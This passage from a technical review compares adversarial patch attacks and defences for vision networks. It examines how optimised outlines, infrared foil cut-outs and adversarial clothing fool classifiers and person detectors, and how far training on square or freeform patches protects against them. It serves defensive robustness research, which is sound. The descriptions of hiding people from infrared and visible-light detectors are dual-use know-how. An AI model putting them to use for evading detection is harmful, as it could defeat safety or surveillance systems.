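Each step changes both the colours and the ray lengths. If the region exceeds the permitted area, a penalty shrinks it. After 70 of the 100 steps, the method rounds every M(C) to 0 or 1, and the last 30 steps adjust only the colours. The centre stays at a randomly chosen point, but a lopsided outline can still reach towards a more sensitive part of the image, so the method does not fully separate the effect of shape from that of position.

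### Free colours leave little for the outline to add

Chen and colleagues attacked undefended networks using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 500 German road signs. The table uses figures from the paper's appendix to show the percentage of images for which the attack caused a wrong answer. For squares and circles, it shows the better result from two standard attacks. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and ResNet-152 is a convolutional network.

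| Network and images | Shape | 0.5% of image | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Square | 44.3 | 71.0 | 89.5 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| | Circle | 44.8 | 74.4 | 91.2 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| | Optimised | 52.2 | 78.8 | 93.1 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square | 47.0 | 72.0 | 93.5 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| | Circle | 46.9 | 77.2 | 93.5 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| | Optimised | 56.9 | 80.9 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
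| ResNet-152, road signs | Square | 14.6 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
| | Circle | 14.8 | 26.0 | 41.8 | 58.4 | 83.2 |
| | Optimised | 15.0 | 27.1 | 42.3 | 61.5 | 85.6 |

The areas are upper limits, and the optimised patches were usually somewhat smaller than the circles and squares. On ImageNet, optimising the outline helps most when the patch is tiny, adding 7 to 10 points at 0.5% of the image. At 3% and above it adds almost nothing, because nearly every attack succeeds anyway. It also adds less than two points on the road signs, but that explanation doesn't apply there because the fixed shapes leave plenty of room for improvement.

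An irregular outline does not by itself help an attacker. *BadPatch* (2024), which uses an image generator to make natural-looking patches, reports that square patches worked better than irregular ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested defended networks. Against four networks with whole-image adversarial training, the optimised outline always gained less than two points over the best fixed-shape attack, and in one case it did 1.6 points worse than a circle. Against four defences designed for patches, including PatchGuard, the gain was between 0.1 and 2.5 points with patches covering 2% of the image.

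None of these defended networks were trained on patches of one particular shape, so there was no reason to expect them to be weaker against unfamiliar shapes. A network trained on rectangles might be, so the small gains are only modest evidence about DOA.

### With one plain colour, the outline does the damage

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with plain white patches, so that only the outline could change. On ResNet-152, with patches limited to 3% of the image, white circles and squares succeeded on at most 3.3% of the photographs. White patches with optimised outlines succeeded on 23.6%, although they covered only 2.4% of the image on average.

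To test whether the white patches worked simply by hiding something important, the researchers filled in the dents in each optimised outline, producing the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. The filled-in patches hid everything the originals had and covered 5.7% of the image, but succeeded on only 5.0% of the photographs. The dents and points of the outline must therefore have caused most of the damage.

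This also suggests why the outline matters less when the attacker can choose the colours. The attacker can then draw false edges and corners inside a disc without changing its boundary, which is impossible with a white disc.

### Outlines made from Fourier coefficients

An outline that crosses each ray from a central point only once can have spikes, but it cannot bend back on itself like a hook. Chen and colleagues partly overcame this limit by letting the outline cross each ray several times, which raised the attack success rate on ResNet-152 by 1 to 3.5 percentage points.

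Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, use a more flexible description. They draw the outline as a closed curve,

F(t) = Σ cₖ eⁱᵏᵗ, with k running from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π

where the complex number F(t) gives the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the curve. The coefficient c₀ sets the centre, c₁ and c₋₁ define an ellipse, and the other coefficients add progressively finer detail. With K = 10, the attacker adjusts 21 complex coefficients, or 42 ordinary numbers.

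To find the pixels inside the curve, the method calculates each pixel's winding number, which is the number of times the curve goes around it. For a curve that does not cross itself, this is 0 outside and 1 or −1 inside, depending on the curve's direction. The method approximates this number with a sum over points on the curve, takes the absolute value and caps it at 1. The result changes smoothly with the coefficients, so the attacker can use gradients to improve the outline. Penalties keep the fine detail small compared with the basic ellipse, which prevents spikes that would be hard to cut out.

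Wang, Yong and colleagues began by testing seven networks on optimised silhouettes alone, against a black background. With K above 20, most of the networks assigned more than 96% of the silhouettes to the intended ImageNet class. This makes it plausible that a plain patch can mislead a network by adding the outline of something else.

The researchers then attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, by putting a white patch on people in ordinary photographs. In one example, a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area each left the detector at least 93% confident that it had found a person. An optimised outline reduced its confidence to 15.9%. The simple shapes were not optimised, so a well-placed rectangle might have reduced confidence more than the one tested.

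### Hiding a person from an infrared camera

Infrared cameras record heat, so printed colours are useless against them. A patch of insulating material appears as a cold area of nearly uniform brightness, which leaves the attacker little to choose except its shape, size and position.

In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised a Fourier outline with full access to a YOLOv3 detector trained on infrared images. They cut the outline from insulation foil and attached it to a person who walked towards the camera from 45 to 15 metres away. The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, at three confidence thresholds. The detector reports a person only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

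| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10 | 92 | 100 |
| 25–35 m | 11 | 60 | 88 |
| 15–25 m | 4 | 16 | 31 |

The paper's main result, a success rate of at least 88% beyond 25 metres, applies at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would defeat the attack about 90% of the time at the same distances, but would probably cause more false alarms. The attack also weakened as the person approached, and Yong and colleagues suggest this is because more detail was then visible.

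Success also depended on factors other than distance. In separate daytime tests at 20 metres, also with a threshold of 0.5, it ranged from 44% with a moving camera to 100% with the patch on the person's back. The physical tests compared the patch with no patch, but not with a plain rectangle of foil, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the outline.

Two simulated experiments more clearly separate the effect of a patch's outline from the effect of having a patch at all. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) optimised both the outline and the position of an infrared patch, which hid the person in 93.6% of images. Position mattered about as much as shape, since success fell to 59.7% with the same outline in random positions and to 54.2% with simple shapes in the optimised position. With neither optimised, success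 was zero.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, designed patches to fool both an infrared and a visible-light detector. They defined the patch's outline with movable points and adjusted them using an evolutionary search, which tries many variations and keeps the best. The optimised outlines succeeded on 73.3% of images. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) reports lower rates for simple shapes of the same size in the same positions: 15.0% for circles, 5.8% for triangles, 2.5% for squares, and 0% and 3.3% for two rectangles.

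Even an attacker who tried all five simple shapes on every image could have succeeded on at most 26.7% of images, the sum of the shapes' separate success rates. A tester who relied on those shapes would have badly underestimated the danger.

The advantage of searching can shrink when the attacker covers more of the body. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) optimised the shape, size and position of small warming and cooling pads. With four pads, each with sides up to 12% of the person's height, the optimised attack succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 23.9% for random, non-overlapping positions. With seven pads of up to 16%, the success rates were 89.9% and 88.4% respectively.

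### Depth estimation is a counterexample

Some driving systems estimate distances from a single camera image. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, attacked such a system with patches on a car, optimising their colours, position and outline together. When they tried to make the car seem farther away, a rectangle and a less constrained four-sided shape each caused an average error of 19.18 metres, and a circle caused 19.27. A rectangle with unoptimised proportions and position still caused an error of 16.53 metres.

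The outline mattered somewhat more when the aim was to make the car blend into the background, with an error of 9.54 metres for the rectangle and about 11.7 metres for the other two shapes. All three shapes are compact, so the experiment provides little evidence about thin or branching outlines.

Zhao and colleagues also tried optimising the colours over the whole car and then cutting out a free-form patch. This caused an error of only 2.93 metres, because the colours no longer suited the smaller region. An attacker who wants both a new outline and adversarial colours evidently needs to optimise them together.

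### What this means for a network trained on rectangles

Suppose a test uses a small set of shapes T, while a real attacker can choose from a larger set S that includes them. For every image,

max over M in S and p of L ≥ max over M in T and p of L

where L is the loss on the image with pattern p in region M. The attacker can always fall back on one of the tested shapes, so having more choices never makes the best attack weaker. The share of images that withstand every shape in S cannot be higher than the share that withstand every shape in T.

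Accuracy on preset shapes is therefore an upper estimate of accuracy against an attacker who searches for the best shape. For example, DOA's accuracy against eyeglass frames is 85.9%, but it could be lower against an attacker who may use any region of the same area. This holds even if the attack on the frames found the most damaging colours, which it probably did not.

The true figure may not be much lower for compact outlines. On ResNet-152, the filled-in versions of the 3% white patches covered about 2,900 pixels. If roughly round, they would be about 61 pixels wide and fit inside the 70 × 70 square Wu and colleagues used to train some of their face models. A network that withstood every pattern in that square would also withstand these patches, however jagged their edges.

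The greater danger comes from outlines that extend beyond the training rectangle, such as a thin band across both eyes and down one cheek. A search over outlines could find shapes that DOA does not protect against. The search by Chen and colleagues may miss many of them because it starts from a disc and keeps one fixed centre. Fourier curves are better suited, as long as the penalties on fine detail do not rule out thin shapes.

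Yong and colleagues ran the closest experiment to such a test. They retrained their infrared detector for one epoch on people wearing patches in simple shapes, including rectangles, triangles, ellipses and stars, and then optimised a new Fourier outline against it. The retrained detector was still vulnerable, but retraining on optimised Fourier outlines did help. DOA may have the same weakness, though the comparison is loose. Plain simple shapes hardly fool a detector, so training on them is much less demanding than training on rectangles filled with adversarial colours.

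No published work appears to test a shape-optimising attack on a classifier or face recognizer trained with DOA. Chen and colleagues cite DOA but left it out of their experiments because, they say, such training is inefficient on a dataset as large as ImageNet. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* had already reported results for a DOA model on ImageNet, and Wu and colleagues have released trained face models, so the test would not require training a new network. It would need to compare an optimised outline with a rectangle of the same area, and let the attacker move both, so that the effect of position is not mistaken for the effect of shape.

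## Does training on irregular shapes close the gap?

Training on irregular shapes closes most of the gap for a network that finds patches so a later step can remove them. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for a classifier like DOA's, which must classify the image correctly with the patch still in it. The nearest substitute, a classifier trained on freely scattered pixels, did badly against squares.

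The best evidence comes from RADAP, a defence that Liu, Shen and colleagues proposed in the paper that reported DOA's poor results on MobileFaceNet. Both RADAP and SAC use a segmenter to mark the patch and then blank it out, but only RADAP learns from random freeform shapes.

### Making random shapes out of noise

RADAP takes its shapes from FMix, a technique for mixing training images. For an image of H × W pixels, the procedure has four steps.

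1. Draw H × W random complex numbers. Each one sets the strength and position of one wave running across the image.
2. Divide each number by f^δ, where f is the frequency of its wave and δ controls the damping. Broad waves then dominate and fine ones fade.
3. Add the waves together with an inverse Fourier transform and keep the real part, which gives a grey image of soft light and dark blotches.
4. Pick a share λ at random and mark the brightest λHW pixels as the region.

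A 4 × 4 image built from three waves shows what the damping does. The first wave runs from left to right, peaks in the second column and completes one cycle in four pixels, so f = 0.25. The second does the same from top to bottom and peaks in the second row. The third is a chequerboard that flips at every pixel in both directions, so f = √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. If the random draw gives them strengths of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, then with δ = 2 the damped strengths are 1/0.0625 = 16, 0.5/0.0625 = 8 and 1.5/0.5 = 3. The waves add up to the following brightness values.

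| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | **13** | 3 | −19 |
| Row 2 | **5** | **27** | **5** | −5 |
| Row 3 | 3 | **13** | 3 | −19 |
| Row 4 | −11 | **11** | −11 | −21 |

The six brightest pixels, in bold, form a cross. Without the damping, the chequerboard would have been the strongest wave, and the six brightest pixels would have touched only at their corners.

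The method sums 12,544 waves for a 112 × 112 face image. The regions have curved edges and often consist of several pieces. Step 4 fixes the area regardless of shape, so the defender can vary area and shape separately.

### A recognizer that tolerates gaps and a segmenter that finds patches

RADAP uses these regions twice. It first trains the face recognizer on photographs with freeform areas blanked out. The blanked areas cover anything from none to all of the image and contain no adversarial colours. This training extends Cutout, the method with blank rectangles that Liu, Shen and colleagues used in their SAC tests.

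The second use is training the segmenter. Liu, Shen and colleagues ran PGD inside freeform regions that covered 2% to 30% of each photograph. They varied the number of steps at random from 1 to 1,000, so the patterns ranged from faint to fully optimised. The segmenter then learned to mark the altered pixels. All its training patches were dodging attacks on one recognizer, MobileFaceNet.

Its loss function gives extra weight to the edge of the region. In ordinary training, every pixel counts equally. RADAP multiplies the loss at each pixel by

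e^(β|∇M|)

where |∇M| measures how sharply the attack region M begins or ends at that pixel. It is 0 in the interior and far outside. Beside a straight vertical or horizontal edge, the filter that Liu, Shen and colleagues use gives 4. With their setting of β = 1, a mistake there costs e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much as one in the middle of the patch.

### Rectangles or freeform shapes in training

To isolate the effect of the training shape, Liu, Shen and colleagues trained one segmenter on adversarial rectangles and another on adversarial freeform regions, both with the ordinary loss, and used the same recognizer with each. The table shows the percentage of photographs the recognizer identified correctly under dodging attacks designed without taking the segmenter into account. The last row gives the result when the defender knows exactly which pixels the attacker changed.

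| Segmenter trained on | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | Freeform regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 78.55 | 92.53 | 86.47 | 92.11 | 65.87 |
| Freeform regions | 91.20 | 92.30 | 87.34 | 92.05 | 78.76 |
| Exact region known | 91.42 | 92.56 | 87.46 | 92.12 | 78.90 |

The training shape made no difference on stickers and random rectangles. On glasses and freeform regions, the segmenter trained on rectangles fell about 13 points short of the best possible result, while the one trained on freeform shapes came within a quarter of a point of it. The freeform test favours the freeform-trained segmenter, because the same generator produced its training shapes and the test regions. Glasses are the fairer test, because neither segmenter had trained on them.

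The edge-weighted loss can recover most of the 13 points without changing the training shape. It raised the rectangle-trained segmenter from 65.87% to 77.57% on freeform regions, but added only 0.10 points for the segmenter trained on freeform regions.

This suggests that the rectangle-trained segmenter could already recognize adversarial patterns and mainly had trouble tracing their outlines, because it had trained only on shapes with straight edges and four corners. If so, training on rectangles teaches a segmenter most of what it needs for other shapes. But a DOA classifier doesn't trace outlines, so it could not benefit from the same remedy.

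The segmenter also worked with other recognizers, although Liu, Shen and colleagues did not retrain it for any of them. With three other closed-set networks, including a transformer, accuracy on glasses was between 91.25% and 93.87%. With the five open-set recognizers on which SAC had failed almost completely, the system accepted 79.63% to 98.83% of genuine pairs when the attacker wore glasses, at the same threshold.

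### Lost facial information and adversarial colours

A patch can harm recognition by hiding part of the face and by adding misleading colours. To separate the two effects, Liu, Shen and colleagues tested each recognizer without a segmenter, first with the region filled with the attacker's pattern and then with the same region blank. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Recognizer | Clean | Glasses, blank | Glasses, attacked | Freeform, blank | Freeform, attacked |
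|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.43 | 64.23 | 0.00 | 55.32 | 5.51 |
| Trained with blank rectangles | 92.97 | 88.70 | 0.00 | 71.93 | 5.71 |
| Trained with blank freeform regions | 94.09 | 91.42 | 0.00 | 78.90 | 6.40 |

The ordinary recognizer lost 25 points when the glasses were blanked out and the remaining 64 because of the adversarial colours. It evidently lost the 25 points because it had never seen a face with holes in it, not because the glasses hid information it needed. The recognizer trained with freeform blanks lost less than 3 points on the same gaps, so the rest of the face must contain nearly everything it needs.

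Most of the improvement comes from training with blanks of any kind. On glasses, rectangular blanks raised accuracy from 64.23% to 88.70%, and freeform blanks added less than 3 points. The shape of the blanks mattered more on freeform regions, where freeform blanks added 7 points over rectangular ones. But as with the segmenter, the same generator produced these test regions and the freeform training blanks.

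None of this training helped while the pattern was still visible. All three recognizers scored 0% against adversarial glasses. A recognizer can therefore lose almost no accuracy when the area around the eyes is hidden and still give the wrong answer every time an attacker fills that area with chosen colours.

### When the attacker knows about the segmenter

The segmenter is itself a neural network, so it is open to adaptive attack. Blanking is a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, which gives no useful gradient. For their adaptive attack, Liu, Shen and colleagues replaced this decision with a smooth curve that the attacker could optimise through.

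The segmenter alone failed badly against this attack. RADAP therefore adds a step called split and fill, which divides a 112 × 112 image into an 8 × 8 grid of cells, each 14 × 14 pixels. If the segmenter marks more than 14 pixels in a cell, this step blanks the whole cell. Otherwise, it removes the marks in that cell. If a patch fills a cell, the attacker has to make the segmenter miss at least 182 of the 196 pixels to keep the cell from being blanked.

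| | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles | Freeform regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter alone, ordinary attack | 91.39 | 92.55 | 87.46 | 92.11 | 78.86 |
| Segmenter alone, adaptive attack | 16.45 | 71.90 | 4.61 | 61.38 | 26.40 |
| With split and fill, ordinary attack | 84.72 | 91.28 | 83.55 | 89.97 | 69.79 |
| With split and fill, adaptive attack | 82.85 | 91.15 | 81.81 | 89.76 | 69.75 |

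Split and fill made the segmenter hard to fool, which training on freeform shapes had not done by itself. However, it lost 7 points on glasses and 9 on freeform regions when the attacker ignored the segmenter. Like SAC's completion step, split and fill blanks out more than the segmenter marked, but it works cell by cell, so it can fit a pair of glasses or several separate stickers far more closely than a large square can.

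The adaptive figures may be too favourable to the defence. The attack replaces the decision about each pixel with a smooth curve, but Liu, Shen and colleagues do not describe a similar substitute for the count in each cell. A stronger attacker might try to reduce that count directly to 14 or fewer. The adaptive attack did hardly any better than one that did not account for the segmenter, which could mean the defence is strong or the attack had little useful gradient to follow. The attacks also limited each colour change to 30% of the full range.

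The counting rule can also miss thin shapes. A horizontal line one pixel thick covers exactly 14 pixels in each cell it crosses, and the rule requires more than 14, so the line would stay visible even if the segmenter found every pixel of it. Eight such lines, one for each row of cells, would cover 896 pixels, or 7.1% of the image, slightly more than the 6.5% covered by the original eyeglass frames. Lines this thin might be difficult to print and photograph, and Liu, Shen and colleagues did not test them. Using a different grid size or threshold would change the limit but not eliminate it.

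### A classifier trained on scattered pixels

RADAP's results are about a segmenter, so they don't show that training a classifier on irregular patches would make it robust to them. There appears to be no published test of a classifier trained on adversarial patches of random or mixed shapes.

The omission is a little surprising, because Liu, Shen and colleagues already produce such images. Each of their training photographs contains an adversarial freeform patch, and they know whose face the photograph shows, but they use the images to train only the segmenter. A defender following DOA would instead train the recognizer on them and generate new ones as the recognizer changed.

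Training time may be one reason nobody has done this. Wu, Yang and colleagues report that training a face recognizer with DOA took 376 GPU-hours, compared with 104 for the segmenter in SAC. According to *IPG*, using patches of many sizes and shapes would make both patch generation and training take considerably longer.

Zhong and Liu (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *Sparse-PGD*. They trained classifiers against an attack that can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. The attack scores every pixel, recolours the highest-scoring ones, and then uses gradients to improve both the scores and the colours. It can in principle make any shape within the pixel limit, including a line, a heart or a square.

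Zhong and Liu then tested these classifiers against full rows of pixels and against squares, and compared them with classifiers trained specifically on those shapes. The table gives robust accuracy under one of their white-box attacks. ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Attack region | No defence | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the same shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row (32 pixels) | 1.0 | 54.6 | 77.3 |
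| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 squares (18 pixels) | 1.9 | 46.9 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 square (25 pixels) | 1.7 | 26.7 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-100, one row (224 pixels) | 5.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 squares (200 pixels) | 4.6 | 10.6 | 35.8 |

Training on one shape gave some protection against the others in every case, but always much less than training on the tested shape. On ImageNet-100, the classifier trained on scattered pixels was within 11 points of the row-trained classifier when tested on rows, but less than a third as accurate as the square-trained classifier when tested on squares. Zhong and Liu see this as an inherent limit of adversarial training, which protects poorly against kinds of change not included in the training.

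Most of these squares were among the changes permitted in training. The ImageNet-100 classifier trained against an attacker who could alter up to 1,200 pixels, and two 10 × 10 squares cover only 200. The more likely problem is that the training attack hardly ever found such arrangements.

Zhong and Liu's tests support this explanation. When they combined their white-box attacks with a random search, the ImageNet-100 classifier kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 freely chosen pixels, but only 10.0% against two 10 × 10 squares. An attacker who can choose any 200 pixels can choose those two squares, so the classifier's true accuracy against free pixels can't be higher than 10.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.7% against 20 free pixels and 46.7% against two 3 × 3 squares. The free attack missed many successful patterns because it had so many arrangements to search.

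A defender who adds irregular shapes to DOA could run into the same problem. A larger set of permitted shapes helps only if the training attack can find the harmful ones in a few steps. Zhong and Liu used 20 steps per image in training. Drawing a random freeform region and optimising only its colours, as RADAP does, would be easier than searching over every arrangement of pixels, but it could miss the worst shapes.

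They did not do the reverse and test classifiers trained on squares against rows or scattered pixels, which would have addressed more directly whether DOA transfers. Their method makes such a test possible, since it can stamp any pattern, such as a heart, a star or a letter, at the positions that do the most damage.

### Training for a range of sizes

BagCert, the certified defence that Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, proposed, covers different patch sizes without generating any patches. Its network makes many separate decisions, each based on a small window of the image known as a receptive field. At every position, the network casts a vote of 0 or 1 for each class, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch can change only the votes whose windows it touches. The answer is certain to stay the same if, for every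 rival class,

(lead of the correct class among untouched votes) > (number of positions touched)

because the worst an attacker can do at each touched position is to give the rival a vote and take one from the correct class.

For training, Metzen and Yatsura assume that the number of positions a patch touches is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum R. The resulting loss is −min(m, M), where m is the correct class's average lead per position over its closest rival and M is 2R divided by the number of positions. The loss rewards a larger lead only until the lead would be large enough for the biggest patch considered. It depends on how many positions a patch can touch, not on the patch's outline, so BagCert varies size in training but not shape.

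One such network, with 7 × 7 windows, classified 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 60% against 5 × 5 squares. Without retraining, it certified at least 40% of images against 24-pixel rectangles of every proportion tested, including a line 24 pixels long. The certified accuracy of a competing method, which processes the image in vertical strips, fell almost to zero against wide, flat patches of 24 × 1 and 12 × 2 pixels.

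Lines are harder for BagCert than squares because of the size of its windows. A 5 × 5 square can affect (5 + 6)² = 121 votes, while a 24 × 1 line can affect (24 + 6) × (1 + 6) = 210, although it has one pixel fewer. Both numbers are within the range the network was trained for, since M = 0.5 on a 32 × 32 grid of votes gives R = 256. Metzen and Yatsura tested only rectangles. The same proof would work for a heart or a pair of glasses, but the winning class would need a large enough margin to allow for all the windows the shape touches.

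### Varying the pattern instead of the shape

Other recent attempts to broaden training do not vary the shape of the patches. *IPG* (Incremental Patch Generation) makes many different patches quickly by optimising each one on a new random subset of the images. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, whereas the usual method took 49 hours for one. All of the patches were 64 × 64 squares.

After the researchers trained an object detector on images with 50 of these patches, the patches' attack success rate fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. But new patches optimised against the retrained detector succeeded 58.8% of the time, almost as often as the original patches had before the training. The new patches had the same shape and used the same method of attack, and differed only in pattern. A large collection of finished patches is thus a poor replacement for DOA's procedure, which computes a new attack on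 the current network at every training step. The same would probably be true of a fixed collection of irregular patches.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied detectors that only decide whether an image contains a patch. They trained each detector on one of ten patches and tested it on the other nine. On the patch used in training, the best combination of network and classifier was correct about 99% of the time. On unseen patches, the best average was 79.9% for everyday photographs from COCO and 76.9% for ImageNet. The detector with the best COCO average ranged from 73% to 86% on that dataset, depending on the training patch. The patches differ in pattern, and Kumar and Agarwal did not examine the effect of shape.

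*Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) varies the patch shape. Its detector compares parts of an image with a stored collection of square, round, triangular and realistic-looking patches, and flags the image if any part is similar enough to one of them. A defender can add a new shape to the collection without retraining anything. Because the method doesn't train a network on these shapes, it doesn't show whether such training would make a network robust to them.

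## Do detectors trained on square patches resist adversarial clothing?

Training on square patches alone gives a person detector almost no protection against adversarial clothing. Li and colleagues' method, PBCAT, which combines patch training with faint changes to the whole image, does much better. The experiments are limited evidence about the effect of shape, because clothing also covers a much larger area than a patch, and the detector trained only on square patches failed against square patches too.

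### Patterns that cover a garment

A person detector draws a box around each person in an image and gives the box a confidence score. AdvPatch, an early attack on such detectors, puts one square pattern on the person's body. Each side of the square is 0.2 times the box's diagonal, so the square covers about 12% of a box that is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide.

The square loses its effect when the person turns and the camera sees only part of it. Repeating the square all over the garment does not solve this, because the camera then sees pieces of several squares. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured this on the detector YOLOv2 using average precision (higher means better detection). A complete AdvPatch lowered the score from 100 to 35.2, while squares cut at random from a tiled AdvPatch lowered it only to 82.7.

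Their attack, AdvTexture, makes every piece of the cloth adversarial. It first trains a network that turns random numbers into a pattern. The network applies the same operation at every position, so the cloth can be any size. The attack then optimises a small block of those numbers that can be repeated to cover the cloth. The crops used in this step wrap around the block's edges, so the pattern also works across the joins. Squares cut at random from the finished texture lowered average precision to 36.2, almost as much as a complete AdvPatch did.

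Hu, Huang and colleagues printed the texture and filmed three people turning in a circle. The attack succeeded on 28.7% of frames with a skirt, 77.1% with a T-shirt and 89.3% with a dress, compared with 9.2% for clothes in random colours, averaged over nine confidence thresholds. The researchers attribute the differences between garments to the area visible to the camera, though the garments also cover different parts of the body.

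*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvCaT, a method that makes the adversarial pattern look like ordinary camouflage. Each of a few colours has its own set of movable points, and a pixel tends to take the colour of the nearest point, which divides the cloth into irregular blotches. The attacker moves the points while rendering a three-dimensional person in a shirt and trousers from many angles. Printed AdvCaT clothes hid their wearers from the detector Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of test images, while random camouflage hid them in none.

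AdvTexture and AdvCaT both cover a much larger area than AdvPatch, and their outline follows the arms and legs and changes with the wearer's pose. AdvTexture repeats one pattern, which AdvCaT doesn't have to do. Clothing doesn't fit inside the square used in training, so robustness to square patches doesn't guarantee robustness to adversarial clothing.

Undefended detectors are much easier to fool when an adversarial pattern covers all the clothing. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the same patterns as a local patch and repeated over all the clothing. With full coverage, the attack success rate against YOLOv5 rose from 12.6% to 62.1% for AdvPatch and from 39.1% to 96.9% for AdvTexture. The two versions differ in area, outline and repetition, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of each.

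### How PBCAT trains a detector

An image can contain many objects, and DOA would have to find a position and optimise a pattern for each one. PBCAT uses a procedure that requires less computation.

1. For each object in a training image, it places a square inside the object's box with a probability of one half. The square's side is √2/5, or about 0.28, of the box's diagonal. Its position is random, because with a fixed position the detector could learn to find the box by looking for the patch.
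2. It divides the square into 8 × 8 = 64 sub-squares.
3. It computes the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the pixels, averages its size within each sub-square and keeps the 32 sub-squares with the highest averages. These form the attack region M.
4. It changes the colours inside M by up to 64 levels out of 255, and adds a faint change of up to 4 levels to every pixel in the image.
5. It uses each gradient computation twice, to update the detector's weights and to strengthen the attack. It repeats this eight times on each batch of images, so the attack improves while the detector learns.

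The training image is therefore

x + Mδₚ + δ_g, with ‖δₚ‖∞ ≤ 64 and ‖δ_g‖∞ ≤ 4

where δₚ is the patch pattern and δ_g the faint change. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for whole-image adversarial training alone.

The 32 sub-squares together cover half of the original square, an area of ½ × (√2/5)² = 0.2². PBCAT therefore trains on regions with the same total area as an AdvPatch square, but usually broken into pieces.

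### Results against clothing

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs of 80 kinds of object and tested how well it detected people. The attacker had full knowledge of each defence. With PBCAT, average precision was 60.2 against AdvTexture and 56.4 against AdvCaT, compared with 30.5 and 39.6 for the best earlier defence, whole-image adversarial training. Ten defences that do not use adversarial training, including the square-trained patch locator SAC, scored at most 6.0 against either attack.

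Clean accuracy fell only slightly on ordinary photographs of people, from an average precision of 96.2 to 95.4. On the rendered scenes used for the clothing tests, average precision rose from 86.4 to 92.5.

The AdvTexture result depends partly on what counts as detecting a person. Li and colleagues count a box only if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Under that rule, AdvTexture succeeded against an undefended Faster R-CNN in 99.98% of the tests by Hu, Chu and colleagues. When Hu, Chu and colleagues required an overlap of only one tenth, its success rate fell to 21.73%, because the detector had usually detected the person but drawn a box of the wrong size. Some of PBCAT's gain on AdvTexture may therefore come from more accurate boxes. This caveat doesn't apply to AdvCaT, which succeeded over 99% of the time under both rules.

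### What the failure of patch-only training shows

The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision after different kinds of training. The figures for ordinary and whole-image training come from the main comparison, and the others come from the experiments on PBCAT's components.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
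| Whole image only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and whole image | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random sub-squares and whole image | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| PBCAT (sub-squares chosen by gradient) | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

The 63.3 for PBCAT against AdvTexture appears as 60.2 in the main results, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Patch-only training failed almost completely against both kinds of clothing, but it also left the detector slightly worse than an undefended one against AdvPatch, which has the same shape as the training patches. As with DOA on MobileFaceNet, the defence failed on the shape it was trained on, so the result can't show whether protection transfers to other shapes. One reason for the failure may be that the training patches could change each colour by at most 64 levels, while AdvPatch can use any printable colour.

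Adding square patches to whole-image training raised average precision against AdvPatch, a square patch attack, by 16.7 points. Against the clothing attacks AdvTexture and AdvCaT, average precision was 5.6 and 20.1 points lower than with whole-image training alone. Training on squares therefore made the detector more robust to squares but not to clothing, and may have made it less robust to clothing. The comparison is imperfect because the whole-image detector was an earlier released model, although PBCAT follows much of the same training recipe.

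Even this result cannot be attributed to shape alone, because the clothing also covers several times the area of the square patch, and the tests use rendered people instead of photographs.

### Does breaking up the square help?

Replacing the full square with the sub-squares that have the largest gradients raised average precision by 38.4 points against AdvTexture and 36.9 against AdvCaT. The gain may not come from the irregular shape, because the change also moved the attack to the pixels where it does the most damage. It may also have halved the attacked area, but Li and colleagues do not give the size of the full square used in this comparison.

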